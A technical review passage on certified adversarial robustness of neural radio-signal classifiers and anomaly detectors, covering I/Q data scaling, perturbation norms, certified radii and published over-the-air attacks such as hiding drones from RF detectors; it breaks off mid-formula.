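# Certified adversarial robustness of radio-signal classifiers and anomaly detectors: threat models and certified radii

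## Radio signals, the models that read them, and what a certificate promises

Radio-signal classification means identifying a property of a received transmission, such as how it encodes data or which device sent it, from a short recording. Engineers increasingly use neural networks for this task in spectrum monitoring, military listening and radios that share frequencies without fixed licences. Like networks that label photographs, these networks can give wrong answers when someone adds a faint, carefully computed interfering signal. Certified adversarial robustness is the branch of machine learning that tries to rule out such errors by proof. For a given recording, it provides a certified radius, which is a distance with a proof that no interference smaller than it changes the network's decision. Measuring this distance requires representing recordings as sets of numbers.

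### From the antenna to the window

A radio wave produces a voltage in the antenna that oscillates at the carrier frequency, typically millions or billions of times a second. The transmitter encodes the message in much slower changes to the strength and timing of that oscillation. To recover these changes, the receiver multiplies the voltage by two reference oscillations at the carrier frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, then smooths each product and measures both at regular intervals. Each pair of measurements, called an I/Q sample, consists of an in-phase value I and a quadrature value Q. Engineers write the pair as a complex number z = I + jQ, where j is the square root of −1. Its magnitude |z| = √(I² + Q²) is the strength of the wave at that moment, and its angle is the phase.

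A modulation is a rule for encoding data in these numbers. In BPSK (binary phase-shift keying), for example, the transmitter switches the phase between two opposite values, so ideal samples cluster around two points in the I/Q plane. QAM16 uses sixteen points that differ in amplitude as well as phase, and QAM64 uses sixty-four.

Each model input is a window of W consecutive samples. With W = 128, a window holds 256 real numbers, so it is a point in a space of d = 2W = 256 dimensions. O'Shea and West (2016), in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*, stored the window as an array of two rows, I above Q, because the machine-learning tools of the time handled complex numbers poorly. They noted that a network treating the rows as independent channels loses the polar relationship between I and Q. The receiver's reference oscillation has an arbitrary phase relative to the sender's,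 so the same transmission can arrive with every sample rotated by the same angle, which changes all 256 numbers.

### What the models output

The first of three kinds of model that matter here is the modulation classifier, which takes a window, scores each of K known modulations and picks the one with the highest score. Older systems first computed statistics designed by human experts, whereas the neural versions mostly take in raw I/Q samples, according to *The RFML Ecosystem*, a survey of radio machine learning by Wong, Clark and colleagues (2020).

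A transmitter identifier has the same form of output, but its classes are individual devices. It relies on small, consistent manufacturing flaws, such as an imbalance between the I and Q paths or slight amplifier distortion, which distinguish even two units of the same model made side by side. A modulation classifier should ignore these flaws. Wong and colleagues call the differences between devices nearly imperceptible, so the windows of two devices probably lie close together, which would leave little room for a large certified radius, though this depends on the devices.

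Anomaly detectors learn what a stretch of spectrum normally looks like and report departures from it. A typical detector assigns each window of signal an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Wong and colleagues describe one detector that predicts raw I/Q samples with a recurrent network and another that works on spectrograms, which show how a signal's energy is spread over frequency and time. The type of input matters for certification because a radius around a spectrogram covers changes to the spectrogram, and has to be translated before it covers an interfering transmitter's changes to the samples.

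### The common test bed

Most published attacks on modulation classifiers, and most of the few published certificates, use one dataset, RML2016.10a. O'Shea and West generated it in software with GNU Radio, an open toolkit for signal processing. They used a speech podcast as the content for the analogue modulations and the works of Shakespeare, scrambled to make all symbols equally likely, for the digital ones. They then passed the signals through a simulated channel with drifting clocks and carrier frequencies, fading, echoes and Gaussian noise, and cut windows of 128 samples from the result at random times.

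The dataset holds 220,000 windows, with 1,000 for each of 11 modulations at each of 20 signal-to-noise ratios, from −20 to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB. Eight modulations are digital (BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK, QAM16, QAM64, PAM4, CPFSK and GFSK) and three are analogue (WBFM, AM-DSB and AM-SSB). Every 10 dB is a factor of 10 in energy, so at −20 dB the noise has 100 times the energy of the signal, and no classifier does well there. Accuracy averaged over the whole dataset is therefore low even without an attack. The split into training and test data also varies between papers, for example half and half in the early attack papers and 60/20/20 in *SigNet* (2020), so their figures are only roughly comparable.

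DeepSig, which distributes the data, now offers its early datasets for historical and educational use and recommends that researchers record real signals for new work. But *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (July 2026) and *HFEMCNet* (September 2026) still report results on RML2016.10a. Both also use its larger successor, RML2018.01a, which has 24 modulations and more than 2.5 million windows of 1,024 samples.

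VT-CNN2, the usual network for this data, has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the window, followed by two fully connected layers. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, trained it on half of the windows and tested it on the rest. The network is only a baseline, because O'Shea and West optimised it for an earlier dataset and wrote that they had not tuned it for this one.

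One class is defective, but two papers disagree about which one. *SafeAMC* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2021) reports that errors in the generation process turned the AM-DSB windows into Gaussian noise. Measurements in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) point to AM-SSB instead. The paper's low-pass filter let through about 96% of the energy of AM-DSB windows but only about 10% of that of AM-SSB windows. A filter of that width would let through about 10% of the energy of noise spread evenly over all frequencies. Anyone who certifies a model by adding Gaussian noise to its input should examine the defective class separately, because a noisy window of any modulation may resemble it.

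### How large is a perturbation?

Here, x is the clean window and δ is the perturbation, the difference between the attacked and clean windows at the model's input. An adversarial example is a window x + δ, with δ small, on which the model's decision differs from its decision on x. Kim and colleagues instead use δ for the waveform the attacker transmits, which can differ greatly from the perturbation at the model's input because the channel alters it before it reaches the receiver.

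"Small" needs a norm, a rule that assigns a length to δ. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of squares of all coordinates, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σδᵢ²). The maximum norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute coordinate. For a window of 256 coordinates the two obey

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 16 ‖δ‖∞,

since √256 = 16, so a bound in one norm always yields a bound in the other, at the price of a factor of up to 16.

For radio, the Euclidean norm has a physical meaning because its square is the energy of the perturbation. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, chose it for that reason, as did *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (2020) and *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025). Another advantage is that rotating all I/Q samples by a common phase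 leaves the Euclidean norm unchanged, while it can change the maximum norm. For example, a sample with I = 1 and Q = 0 has maximum norm 1, which falls to about 0.71 after a 45-degree rotation, although the wave is as strong as before. Maroto and colleagues nevertheless use the maximum norm, which is common in image research, so one has to check the norm before comparing two papers.

A norm alone does not tell an engineer whether an interfering signal is weak. Sadeghi and Larsson therefore proposed two ratios. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) divides the energy of the perturbation by that of the signal, and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) divides it by the energy of the receiver noise. In decibels,

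PSR = PNR − SNR,

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. Take a signal 10 dB above the noise and a perturbation 10 dB below it: SNR is 10 dB, PNR is −10 dB, and PSR is −20 dB. The perturbation has a hundredth of the signal's energy and a tenth of its amplitude. Later work adopted the measure, for example *Conformal Shield* (2024), a method for detecting attacks, while Zhang and colleagues and Maroto and colleagues give the signal-to-perturbation ratio, which is the same number with the opposite sign.

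The formula treats the signal as free of noise, but a recorded window always contains some. Dividing by the energy of the whole window, which is what can be computed from the data file, changes the result by only 0.4 dB at an SNR of 10 dB but by much more at the bottom of the range. At an SNR of −20 dB, a perturbation with a PNR of −10 dB has a PSR of +10 dB by the formula and about −10 dB relative to the window.

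### The scale of the stored windows

A certified radius is a length in the units of the model's input. To turn it into a PSR one needs the length of the clean window:

PSR = 20 log₁₀(‖δ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂).

O'Shea and West write that they scaled each stored example "to unit energy in each 128-sample data vector", and *SigNet* repeats this. Energy normally means the sum of squared magnitudes, so every window's Euclidean norm would be exactly 1. Published attack results on the dataset do not fit that reading. Zhang and colleagues used Euclidean budgets of 0.015 and 0.03. For windows of norm 1, these would be PSRs of about −36 and −30 dB, but Zhang and colleagues report ratios mostly near −15 dB for their attacks.

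Dividing each window by the sum of its magnitudes, so that Σ|z| = 1, fits much better. A window of constant amplitude then has 128 samples of magnitude 1/128 and a Euclidean norm of 1/√128, or about 0.088, so a budget of 0.015 corresponds to −15.4 dB. This agreement is weak evidence by itself, because a budget applied to each coordinate separately would also give a far stronger attack than −36 dB.

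Differences between the modulations are stronger evidence of how the windows were normalized. If every window had the same Euclidean norm, a perturbation of fixed length would have the same PSR for every modulation. If instead the magnitudes sum to 1, windows with uneven amplitude have larger norms and therefore lower PSRs. For Gaussian noise, the PSR would be 1.05 dB lower than for a constant-amplitude window. For each modulation, Zhang and colleagues list the PSR after their filter and the filter's effect on signal and perturbation, which together give the PSR before filtering. That PSR is −14.6 dB for the frequency modulations WBFM, GFSK and CPFSK, whose amplitude is nearly constant, and −15.65 dB for the noise-like AM-SSB. The gap is within a few hundredths of a decibel of the 1.05 dB predicted for magnitudes that sum to 1.

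This is still an inference from somebody else's measurements. DeepSig's page links to the generation software, and the file itself allows a direct test: compute Σ|z| and √(Σ|z|²) for a few windows and see which equals 1. Anyone who certifies a model should do this on the data as the model receives it, because loading code often rescales. TorchSig, a software library for machine learning on radio signals, offers both scalings through one setting and uses the Euclidean one by default. The choice shifts every conversion by 21 dB:

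| PSR | Length of δ if the window's norm is 0.088 | Length of δ if the window's norm is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 dB | 0.028 | 0.32 |
| −20 dB | 0.0088 | 0.10 |
| −30 dB | 0.0028 | 0.032 |

A radius of 0.01 would thus cover a perturbation with a hundredth of the signal's energy under one scaling and only a ten-thousandth under the other.

### Surviving an attack, training against attacks, and proof

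Papers on robust radio classifiers report similar-sounding results that support very different conclusions. The most common result is accuracy under a tested attack. Researchers run a particular algorithm that searches for harmful perturbations and count how many windows the model still classifies correctly. For each possible label, Sadeghi and Larsson's algorithm finds the direction in which a small step most favours that label, then uses bisection to find the shortest step in that direction that changes the decision. It keeps the shortest of these steps. With perturbations about as strong as the noise, the algorithm could make VT-CNN2 misclassify every window at the three SNRs they tried.

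A successful attack proves that a perturbation of that size can change the model's decision. A failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, because a better search might have succeeded. Sadeghi and Larsson built their algorithm because the standard one-step method often failed to fool the classifier and used larger perturbations than necessary when it succeeded. At equal power, Gaussian jamming did much less damage than their designed perturbations, so random noise is an even weaker test.

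Adversarial training uses attacks to improve the model. In the version of Maroto and colleagues, the trainer looks for the network parameters θ that minimise the average, over the training windows, of the worst loss within a given perturbation size:

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ),

where L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is, and yᵢ the true label. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a realistic network. The authors approximated it with seven steps in the direction in which the loss grows, then updated the parameters on the perturbed window and began again.

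On RML2018.01a, adversarial training made one convolutional network more robust but less accurate on clean windows. Trained normally, the network classified 45.2% of clean windows correctly and 5.1% under a 20-step attack at a PSR of −20 dB. Training against perturbations of −20 dB raised accuracy under attack to 25.1% and lowered clean accuracy to 37.2%. Training against stronger perturbations, at −15 dB, gave 27.8% under attack and 32.4% on clean windows. For a second network, a ResNet, stronger training perturbations did not increase robustness further.

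None of these percentages guarantees robustness. The 27.8% are the windows on which one 20-step search found no successful attack. Zhang and colleagues' main objection to adversarial training is that it lacks such a guarantee, and they cite work in which adaptive attacks broke adversarially trained models. An adversarially trained network may well withstand every perturbation of a given size on some windows, but its training does not show which windows those are.

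A proven radius closes that gap. The certifier derives, from properties of the model, a statement about all perturbations below a certain length, including those no one has thought of. For the same model, test windows, norm and perturbation size, the quantities stand in a fixed order:

certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under the worst possible attack ≤ accuracy under any tested attack.

The middle quantity is usually impossible to compute. The proof bounds it from below and the attack bounds it from above, so a paper that reports both shows how much remains unknown.

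### Certified radius and certified accuracy

Let g be a model and x a window. A number R is a certified radius for g at x, in the Euclidean norm, if someone has proven that

g(x + δ) = g(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R.

The radius applies to a single window, and another window from the same transmitter generally has a different one. Zhang and colleagues include a confidence level 1 − α in their definition because the most widely used method, randomized smoothing, estimates the radius from the model's outputs on many noisy copies of the window. An unlucky draw of noise can make the estimate too large. The confidence level applies to that estimate and does not mean that a fraction α of attacks will succeed.

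A model's certified accuracy at r is the share of test windows that it classifies correctly, without abstaining, and with a certified radius of at least r. A procedure based on sampling may abstain because its votes are too evenly divided to name a class. Suppose that out of 1,000 windows a model gets 700 right, gets 180 wrong and abstains on 120, and that 410 of the 700 have a radius of 0.01 or more. Its certified accuracy at 0.01 is 41%. Certified accuracy can only fall as r grows, so it can't be interpreted unless r is given.

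This definition includes correctness as a separate condition because a certified radius does not show that a decision is correct. A program that answers "BPSK" to every window of RML2016.10a has an unlimited certified radius everywhere, because no perturbation can change its answer, but it is right on only one window in eleven. Wrong decisions can be just as stable in a serious classifier. For a real window with no known label, the certificate guarantees that an attacker using a perturbation smaller than the radius did not change the decision, but it does not guarantee that the decision was right.

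The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of decision, so attacks may not begin to work just beyond it. A crude proof method can return a small radius, or even zero, for a very stable model. If a window has a certified radius of 0.005 and the smallest known successful perturbation measures 0.02, the true distance lies between the two.

There is also a limit to how large a certified radius should be. Maroto and colleagues found that their adversarially trained network could no longer tell QAM16 from QAM64, and they suspect that perturbations at −20 dB were strong enough to turn a signal of one type into a genuine signal of the other. Suppose a QAM16 window and a QAM64 window lie a distance D apart and a classifier labels both correctly. Their certified regions cannot overlap, because the classifier gives them different labels, so the two radii add up to at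 most D. This bound holds for every certification method, and a radius larger than D around either window would force the classifier to mislabel the other.

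## How attacks on radio classifiers differ from attacks on image classifiers

A certified radius limits the length of the perturbation δ at the model's input, however that perturbation was produced. In most research on image classifiers, the attacker changes this input directly by altering the pixel values of a known image. An attacker of a radio classifier can usually only transmit a waveform, which arrives weaker, rotated in phase and delayed, and is added to a signal and noise that the attacker has never seen. Not every attacker faces all of these obstacles, so a threat model must first specify where the attack comes from.

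### Where the attacker stands

Many studies assume that the attacker has a separate transmitter, so the classifier receives the sum of the attacker's and victim's signals at the receiving antenna. Kim and colleagues study this setup. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, use it to attack modulation classifiers and networks that tell Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G apart. Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, built it with real radio hardware.

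An attacker with a separate transmitter can also exploit how the victim acts on its classifier's decisions. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (2019), the attacker transmits during the short period when a radio listens for a free channel, so that the radio's classifier makes the wrong decision and the radio stays silent. This cut the radio's normalized throughput to 3.13%, while jamming the much longer data transmissions with the same energy cut it only to 41.67%.

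The attacker may instead be the transmitter whose signal the classifier examines. *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, 2019) describes a radio that alters its own waveform to evade a reactive jammer that listens for BPSK signals and jams them. The altered waveform must make the jammer's classifier output QPSK while the radio's partner still decodes the message as BPSK. The signal and the perturbation travel the same path and weaken equally with distance, so the PSR at the classifier is roughly what the transmitter set. If a separate transmitter sends the perturbation, the PSR changes whenever one of the two transmitters moves nearer to the receiver.

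Finally, someone may have access to the stored samples and change the numbers directly, with no radio path in between. Sadeghi and Larsson's attack belongs here. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, discuss an attacker with an antenna, but in their experiments they add the perturbation at the classifier's input, to represent the worst case. The gap between the attacker a paper describes and the attacker it tests is common enough to deserve its own column:

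| Study | Attacker described | Where the experiment adds the perturbation | Does the attacker know the current input? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller | The transmitter itself | In software, to synthetic windows | Yes | Aligned |
| Kim and colleagues | Separate transmitter | In software, after a simulated channel | Yes in the strongest attacks, no in the universal ones | Aligned |
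| Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler | Separate transmitter | In software | Partly, by overhearing it | Aligned and shifted |
| Ma and colleagues | Separate transmitter | In software, at the classifier's input | Both cases | Aligned, delayed and unaligned |
| Gazit and colleagues | Separate transmitter | In software and over the air | No | Unaligned |

### What the channel does to a perturbation

Kim and colleagues published the standard experiment on this question in 2020 and revised it in 2021. They treat each sample of the window separately. If s_j is the jth sample that the victim's transmitter sends and a_j the one that the attacker sends, the receiver records

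r_j = c_j s_j + h_j a_j + n_j,

where the complex numbers c_j and h_j describe the two radio paths and n_j is receiver noise. The clean window x consists of the terms c_j s_j + n_j, and the perturbation at the model's input is δ_j = h_j a_j. Multiplication by a complex number changes the magnitude of a sample and rotates its phase.

Attenuation can stop an attack that would barely have worked, but rotation can stop even a strong one. An efficient perturbation δ points in the direction in which the classifier's loss grows fastest. If the channel rotates every sample by the same angle φ, and δ is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear, the perturbation's effect is multiplied by cos φ. Half of the effect remains at 60 degrees and none at 90, and beyond 90 degrees the perturbation makes the correct answer more likely. If each of 128 samples of equal magnitude rotates by its own random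 angle, typically about a sixteenth of the effect remains, no more than random noise of the same energy would achieve. None of these rotations changes the Euclidean norm of δ, so a certified radius covers the perturbation whether or not the channel has rotated it away from its intended direction.

Simulations by Kim and colleagues support this. They attacked VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB, through a channel with path loss, random shadowing and Rayleigh fading, a common model for signals that arrive by many scattered paths. At low PNR, Sadeghi and Larsson's perturbation, which was designed without accounting for the channel, barely reduced the classifier's accuracy. Attacks that accounted for the channel reduced it significantly. The paper plots accuracy against PNR but lists no values, so its rankings are safer to quote than percentages read off a plot.

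An attack's success also depends on how the attacker uses its knowledge of the channel. One version shaped the waveform so that the channel would restore the intended perturbation exactly. It performed poorly because cancelling the channel uses most of the limited power on the samples that the channel weakens most. The best version kept the intended phase and concentrated its power where the channel was strong. At most perturbation-to-noise ratios (PNRs), its untargeted form, which could cause any error, beat the attacks aimed at a particular wrong class. Those targeted attacks had only ten directions to choose from, one for each wrong modulation.

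Two features of the experiment limit its use for certification. The power budget applies to the waveform the attacker sends, whereas a certified radius applies only to the perturbation energy that reaches the receiver. The paper does not state at which end of the channel it measures the perturbation for its PNR. The channel model is also unusual in that it has no echoes to mix neighbouring samples of the attacker's signal and gives each sample its own fading term. The paper does not state how neighbouring terms are related. If they are independent, the simulated channel scrambles a perturbation far more thoroughly than a real channel between stationary radios, which hardly changes over 128 samples. This may partly explain why channel-blind attacks failed.

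Even so, an attacker who wants to compensate for the channel to the victim's receiver has to measure it first. This can be difficult in practice because a receiver that only monitors the spectrum may never transmit a signal the attacker could use for the measurement.

A transmission also reaches every receiver in range, each through a different channel. In a test with two receivers, Kim and colleagues found that a perturbation made for the first had no effect on the second. Sensors in different places do not necessarily protect each other, though, because a single perturbation designed for both channels together could fool both classifiers at once. This joint perturbation did better than a weighted sum of two perturbations designed separately. The attacker in this test knew both networks, both received signals and both channels. One transmitted waveform produces a separate δ at each receiver,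 so the receiver with the strongest path from the attacker needs the largest certified radius.

### An input the attacker has not seen

The strongest attacks in the same paper use the exact window that the victim's receiver records, including noise generated inside the receiver, which no outside transmitter can measure. These attacks are useful as a worst case, but an attacker with only an antenna could not carry them out as described.

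A universal perturbation avoids this difficulty because the attacker computes one waveform in advance, from other signals, and uses it on every window. Kim and colleagues built such perturbations from 40 previously collected windows. In their simulation, knowing the exact channel helped the attacker more than knowing the input. Their best universal perturbation, computed with the exact channel, did more damage than an attack that used the current window but only the channel's statistics. At high PNR, it also did more damage than the channel-cancelling attack, which used both the current window and the exact channel.

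Attacks are also weaker when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network. In the same experiments, a universal perturbation computed on a substitute network with the same architecture but different weights worked about as well as the attacks with limited channel information. When the substitute had one extra layer of 256 units, the attack was only about as good as a channel-blind one at high PNR. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler tested finer levels of knowledge against recurrent networks that recognise Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G. A substitute that differed only in its random starting weights was nearly as useful to the attacker as the real network, while a convolutional substitute gave the weakest attack. On the modulation data, even the attacks made with the least knowledge did more harm than Gaussian noise of equal power.

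A certificate does not account for any of this, and it holds even against an attacker who knows the window, the noise, the channel and the weights. The model may therefore be much safer against a real transmitter than its certified accuracy suggests, but the certificate does not measure how much safer.

### Timing

Kim and colleagues' attacks all assume that the perturbation arrives synchronized with the victim's signal. An image perturbation has a fixed position in the picture, but propagation delays and the attacker's processing time can shift a radio perturbation relative to the signal. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler distinguish shifts by a fraction of a window from shifts by whole windows. A universal perturbation is the same for every window, so it remains effective when it arrives whole windows late, but a shift by part of a window can spoil it too. They report that low-power attacks computed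 for particular inputs reduced accuracy significantly despite imperfect alignment.

Guesmi and Alouani (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems*, found attacks to be much more sensitive to time shifts than Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler did. They studied ultra-wideband radar, which sends pulses a few nanoseconds long and recognises cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams by their echoes. Their classifier was right on 99.31% of clean test signals. When the perturbation was perfectly aligned with the signal, a standard iterative attack succeeded on 87% of signals at a small amplitude and on 98% at a larger one. Random time shifts greatly reduced the success rate, and the weaker perturbations no longer had any effect. The two findings may differ because of the signals, the classifiers or the size of the shifts, so neither can be assumed to hold for a new receiver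 without a test.

Ma and colleagues measured how much poor timing weakens attacks on transmitter identification. Their system recognised ten devices that use LoRa, a low-power radio standard for sensors, from the eight identical frequency sweeps at the start of each packet. To imitate an attacker who must detect a packet before attacking it, they left the first two sweeps untouched and added a further delay of up to a millisecond. A sweep lasts about a millisecond at their settings, so a quarter or more of the input stayed clean. This delayed perturbation did less damage than a perfectly aligned one but more than a continuous, unaligned one. With more power, it did almost as much damage as the aligned one.

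The same study shows how much the attacker gains from knowing the packet. With full knowledge of the network and the packet, an iterative attack at a PSR of −30 dB lowered the convolutional network's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%. The paper also reports 96.2% errors for the same method at −54 dB. The two results are hard to reconcile, because the paper states that errors increase with PSR, yet the second perturbation caused slightly more errors with about 1/250 of the energy. Making the network misclassify packets as coming from one chosen device took far more power. This attack succeeded on 21.3% of packets at −30 dB, 71.6% at −25 dB and 98.9% at −5 dB.

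At −40 dB, packet-specific attacks fooled the two recurrent networks almost every time, whereas universal attacks succeeded on about 80% of packets for one network and 60% for the other. The success rate of universal attacks levelled off at 90% as the perturbation grew stronger. They made every packet look as if it came from the same one of the ten devices, so they failed on the 10% of packets that did come from that device.

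In their most realistic test, Ma and colleagues computed a universal perturbation from one set of devices on one type of network, then applied it with the delay to packets from other devices on another type of network. At −18 dB it produced an error rate of 81.7% (the paper's conclusion gives 80.5%), while Gaussian noise of equal power caused almost no errors. But they never transmitted the perturbation over the air, and the classifier's input was a spectrogram processed to remove channel effects. The spectrogram of a sum of two signals is not the sum of their spectrograms, so it is unclear whether any transmitter could produce the perturbation they added. The −18 dB figure also compares values in the spectrogram, so it is a poor guide to transmit power.

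### An attack that worked over the air

Gazit and colleagues designed an attack that requires neither a known input nor synchronisation. Their target was a system that detects drones by their radio emissions. The system converts a recording of about a million I/Q samples, or 8.5 milliseconds, into a spectrogram. An object-detection network of the kind used on photographs then locates each drone's signal and identifies its type. The attack aims to hide one type of drone while the system continues to report the others. A separate transmitter continuously repeats a fixed waveform about half a millisecond long. The researchers computed the waveform on the I/Q samples so that ordinary radio hardware could transmit it, and applied random time shifts during the computation so that it would work at any offset.

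In software, at a PSR of −10 dB, an attacker with the detector's weights could use the waveform to reduce average precision for the main drone, the Mavic 2 Zoom, from at least 0.90 on all five detectors to at most 0.08. Average precision falls with both missed and false detections. When the attacker had never used the victim's architecture, average precision fell to between 0.33 and 0.64. Gaussian noise of the same power had practically no effect. Results for the other drones were more mixed. Against the Mavic Pro, a waveform computed on substitutes of all five architectures left average precision at 0.90 and 0.92 on two detectors but lowered it considerably on the other three.

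The authors then transmitted the waveform in an office, with the drones 3, 5 and 7 metres from the receiving antenna. The percentage of the Mavic 2 Zoom's signals that each detector missed, without and with the attack, was:

| Detector | 3 m | 5 m | 7 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 1.7 → 100 | 0.9 → 100 | 3.0 → 100 |
| YOLOv8 | 1.0 → 100 | 0.2 → 100 | 1.3 → 99.5 |
| YOLOv9 | 0.7 → 71.5 | 5.2 → 100 | 9.6 → 100 |
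| YOLOv11 | 0.4 → 100 | 1.7 → 100 | 3.0 → 100 |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.9 → 90.3 | 2.9 → 90.7 | 7.6 → 87.5 |

The detectors missed at most 18.3% of the other drones' signals during the attack, and up to 14.7% without it.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a transmitter with neither channel knowledge nor synchronisation can defeat a radio classifier, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The drones were idle and the target stayed on one predetermined channel. The transmit power was also adjusted until the perturbation arrived at the strength used in software, so the tests at three distances do not show the attack's range. The over-the-air attack was compared only with no attack signal, and random noise was tested only in software.

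The result does not contradict Kim and colleagues either. VT-CNN2 takes raw I/Q samples, all of which change when the channel rotates the phase. The drone detectors take spectrogram magnitudes, and rotating the phase of the attacker's whole waveform changes those only where it overlaps with another signal. This input probably made the detectors easier to attack without knowledge of the channel.

A perturbation at −10 dB, as in the drone experiment, has a Euclidean norm about 0.32 times that of the recording. A certificate for the I/Q samples would need a radius at least that large to guarantee that such a perturbation cannot change the classification.

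### What it means for an attack to go unnoticed

Image researchers usually justify small perturbations on the grounds that a person would not see them. Nobody looks at I/Q samples, so radio researchers use several other justifications.

The most common way to hide a perturbation from the receiver is to keep its power low. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler cite a method that detects interference 10 dB below the signal, and conclude that a perturbation stays hidden if its perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is below −10 dB. The receiver's noise helps hide the perturbation. At an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation at this limit is exactly as strong as the noise. However, the limit depends on one detection method, and a better detector would lower it.

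Their figures also help determine how RML2016.10a is scaled, which remains unresolved. They found that the −10 dB limit corresponds to a change of 0.002 in each coordinate. Over 256 coordinates, the change has a Euclidean norm of 0.032, so a typical window has a norm of about 0.1. That is consistent with scaling each window so that its magnitudes sum to 1, and it rules out scaling each window to norm 1.

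A low-power perturbation can still be conspicuous. Guesmi and Alouani found that their first shift-resistant perturbations contained frequencies that no genuine radar echo would have, so a simple filter could remove them. They therefore restricted the perturbation to the radar's band and limited its duration, because a short burst is harder to find by monitoring the spectrum. Gazit and colleagues also require that the system still detect other drones during the attack, because a system that suddenly reported nothing would alert its operator.

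When the transmitter alters its own signal, the natural test is whether the intended receiver can still decode it. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller call a perturbation imperceptible if a receiver can filter it out or correct it, so that the bit-error rate, the share of wrongly decoded bits, stays close to normal. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019) also argues that radio attacks must be judged by bit-error rate. *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks* (2020) includes error-correcting codes, whose redundant bits let the receiver repair some errors. Such a code should let the transmitter use a larger perturbation.

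In 2020 Wong and colleagues argued from this requirement that attacks borrowed from other fields are of limited concern, because a perturbation powerful enough to overcome the channel ruins the communication it was meant to protect. This argument applies to a transmitter that perturbs its own signal. A separate attacker often has no message of its own to protect, and the drone experiment shows what such an attacker can do with a tenth of the signal's power.

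A perturbation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller tried to detect attacks using the peak-to-average power ratio (PAPR), a waveform's highest instantaneous power divided by its mean power. Each modulation has a characteristic distribution of this ratio, which they expected to survive transmission because a simple channel scales high and low amplitudes alike. They perturbed synthetic windows so slightly that plots of the samples looked almost unchanged, then compared the ratios of attacked and clean windows with a statistical test. With 200 windows of each, the test separated the two groups clearly for BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK and less clearly for 16QAM. With 50 of each, it missed the attack on 16QAM and gave a false alarm on BPSK by finding a difference between two groups of clean windows (p = 0.0044). The test therefore needs large batches and cannot judge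 a single window. Wong and colleagues add that an attacker who knows of such a check can probably design the perturbation to pass it.

A certified radius in the Euclidean norm reflects only the first of these meanings, low power. It also covers perturbations that a careful attacker would never use, because a filter would remove them or they would make the message unreadable. It does not protect against an attacker who does not mind being noticed and transmits with more power.

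### Attacks on anomaly detectors

There appears to be little published evidence about attacks on radio anomaly detectors. The closest parallel is in computer networks, where *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) covers detectors built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal inputs, so a large reconstruction error indicates an abnormal one. In the attacks it addresses, the attacker represents a sequence of data packets as a greyscale image, perturbs the image with methods from computer vision and converts it back into packets. This changes the anomaly score but leaves the malicious traffic just as harmful. The principle should also apply to autoencoders for radio signals, but the numerical results would not, because a sender controls the timing of its packets much more precisely than a transmitter controls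 what arrives at somebody else's antenna.

Two radio studies are relevant to anomaly detectors, but neither shows how large a perturbation an anomaly score can withstand. Ma and colleagues cite an attack on a LoRa system that identifies legitimate devices and flags rogue ones, tested with two legitimate and two rogue devices. The drone experiment produced the failure that matters most for an anomaly detector, an unwanted transmitter that goes unreported. But the drone detectors were trained on recordings of the drones they were meant to detect, whereas an anomaly detector is trained only on normal signals.

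The attacker's aim matters more for an anomaly detector than for a classifier. Someone operating an unauthorised transmitter can shape its waveform to stay below the alarm threshold, but must also preserve the message. Another attacker may prefer to cause false alarms until the operator stops trusting the detector. An alarm triggered by a strong, unfamiliar signal is correct, because the spectrum does contain something abnormal. The alarm is false only if the perturbation that triggers it is too weak to deserve an alarm of its own, and the operator has to decide how weak that is.

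## Writing a threat model from the attacker's transmitter and channel

An attacker's hardware has limits in watts, volts and megahertz, whereas a certified radius limits the length of the perturbation at the model's input. To compare them, an engineer lists the waveforms the transmitter can produce, passes them through every channel the attacker might have, and works out what reaches the model after the receiver filters and scales them. The results form the perturbation set, which contains every perturbation the threat model allows.

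### The perturbation set as a formula

Let a be the sequence of complex samples that the attacker transmits, and A the set of all sequences its hardware can produce. Besides weakening, delaying and rotating the waveform, the channel may add echoes. If the attacker's carrier frequency differs slightly from the receiver's, the phase also keeps rotating from one sample to the next. The attacker's contribution to the receiver's nth sample is then

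p_n = e^(j(2πνn + φ)) Σ_k h_k a_(n−k−τ),

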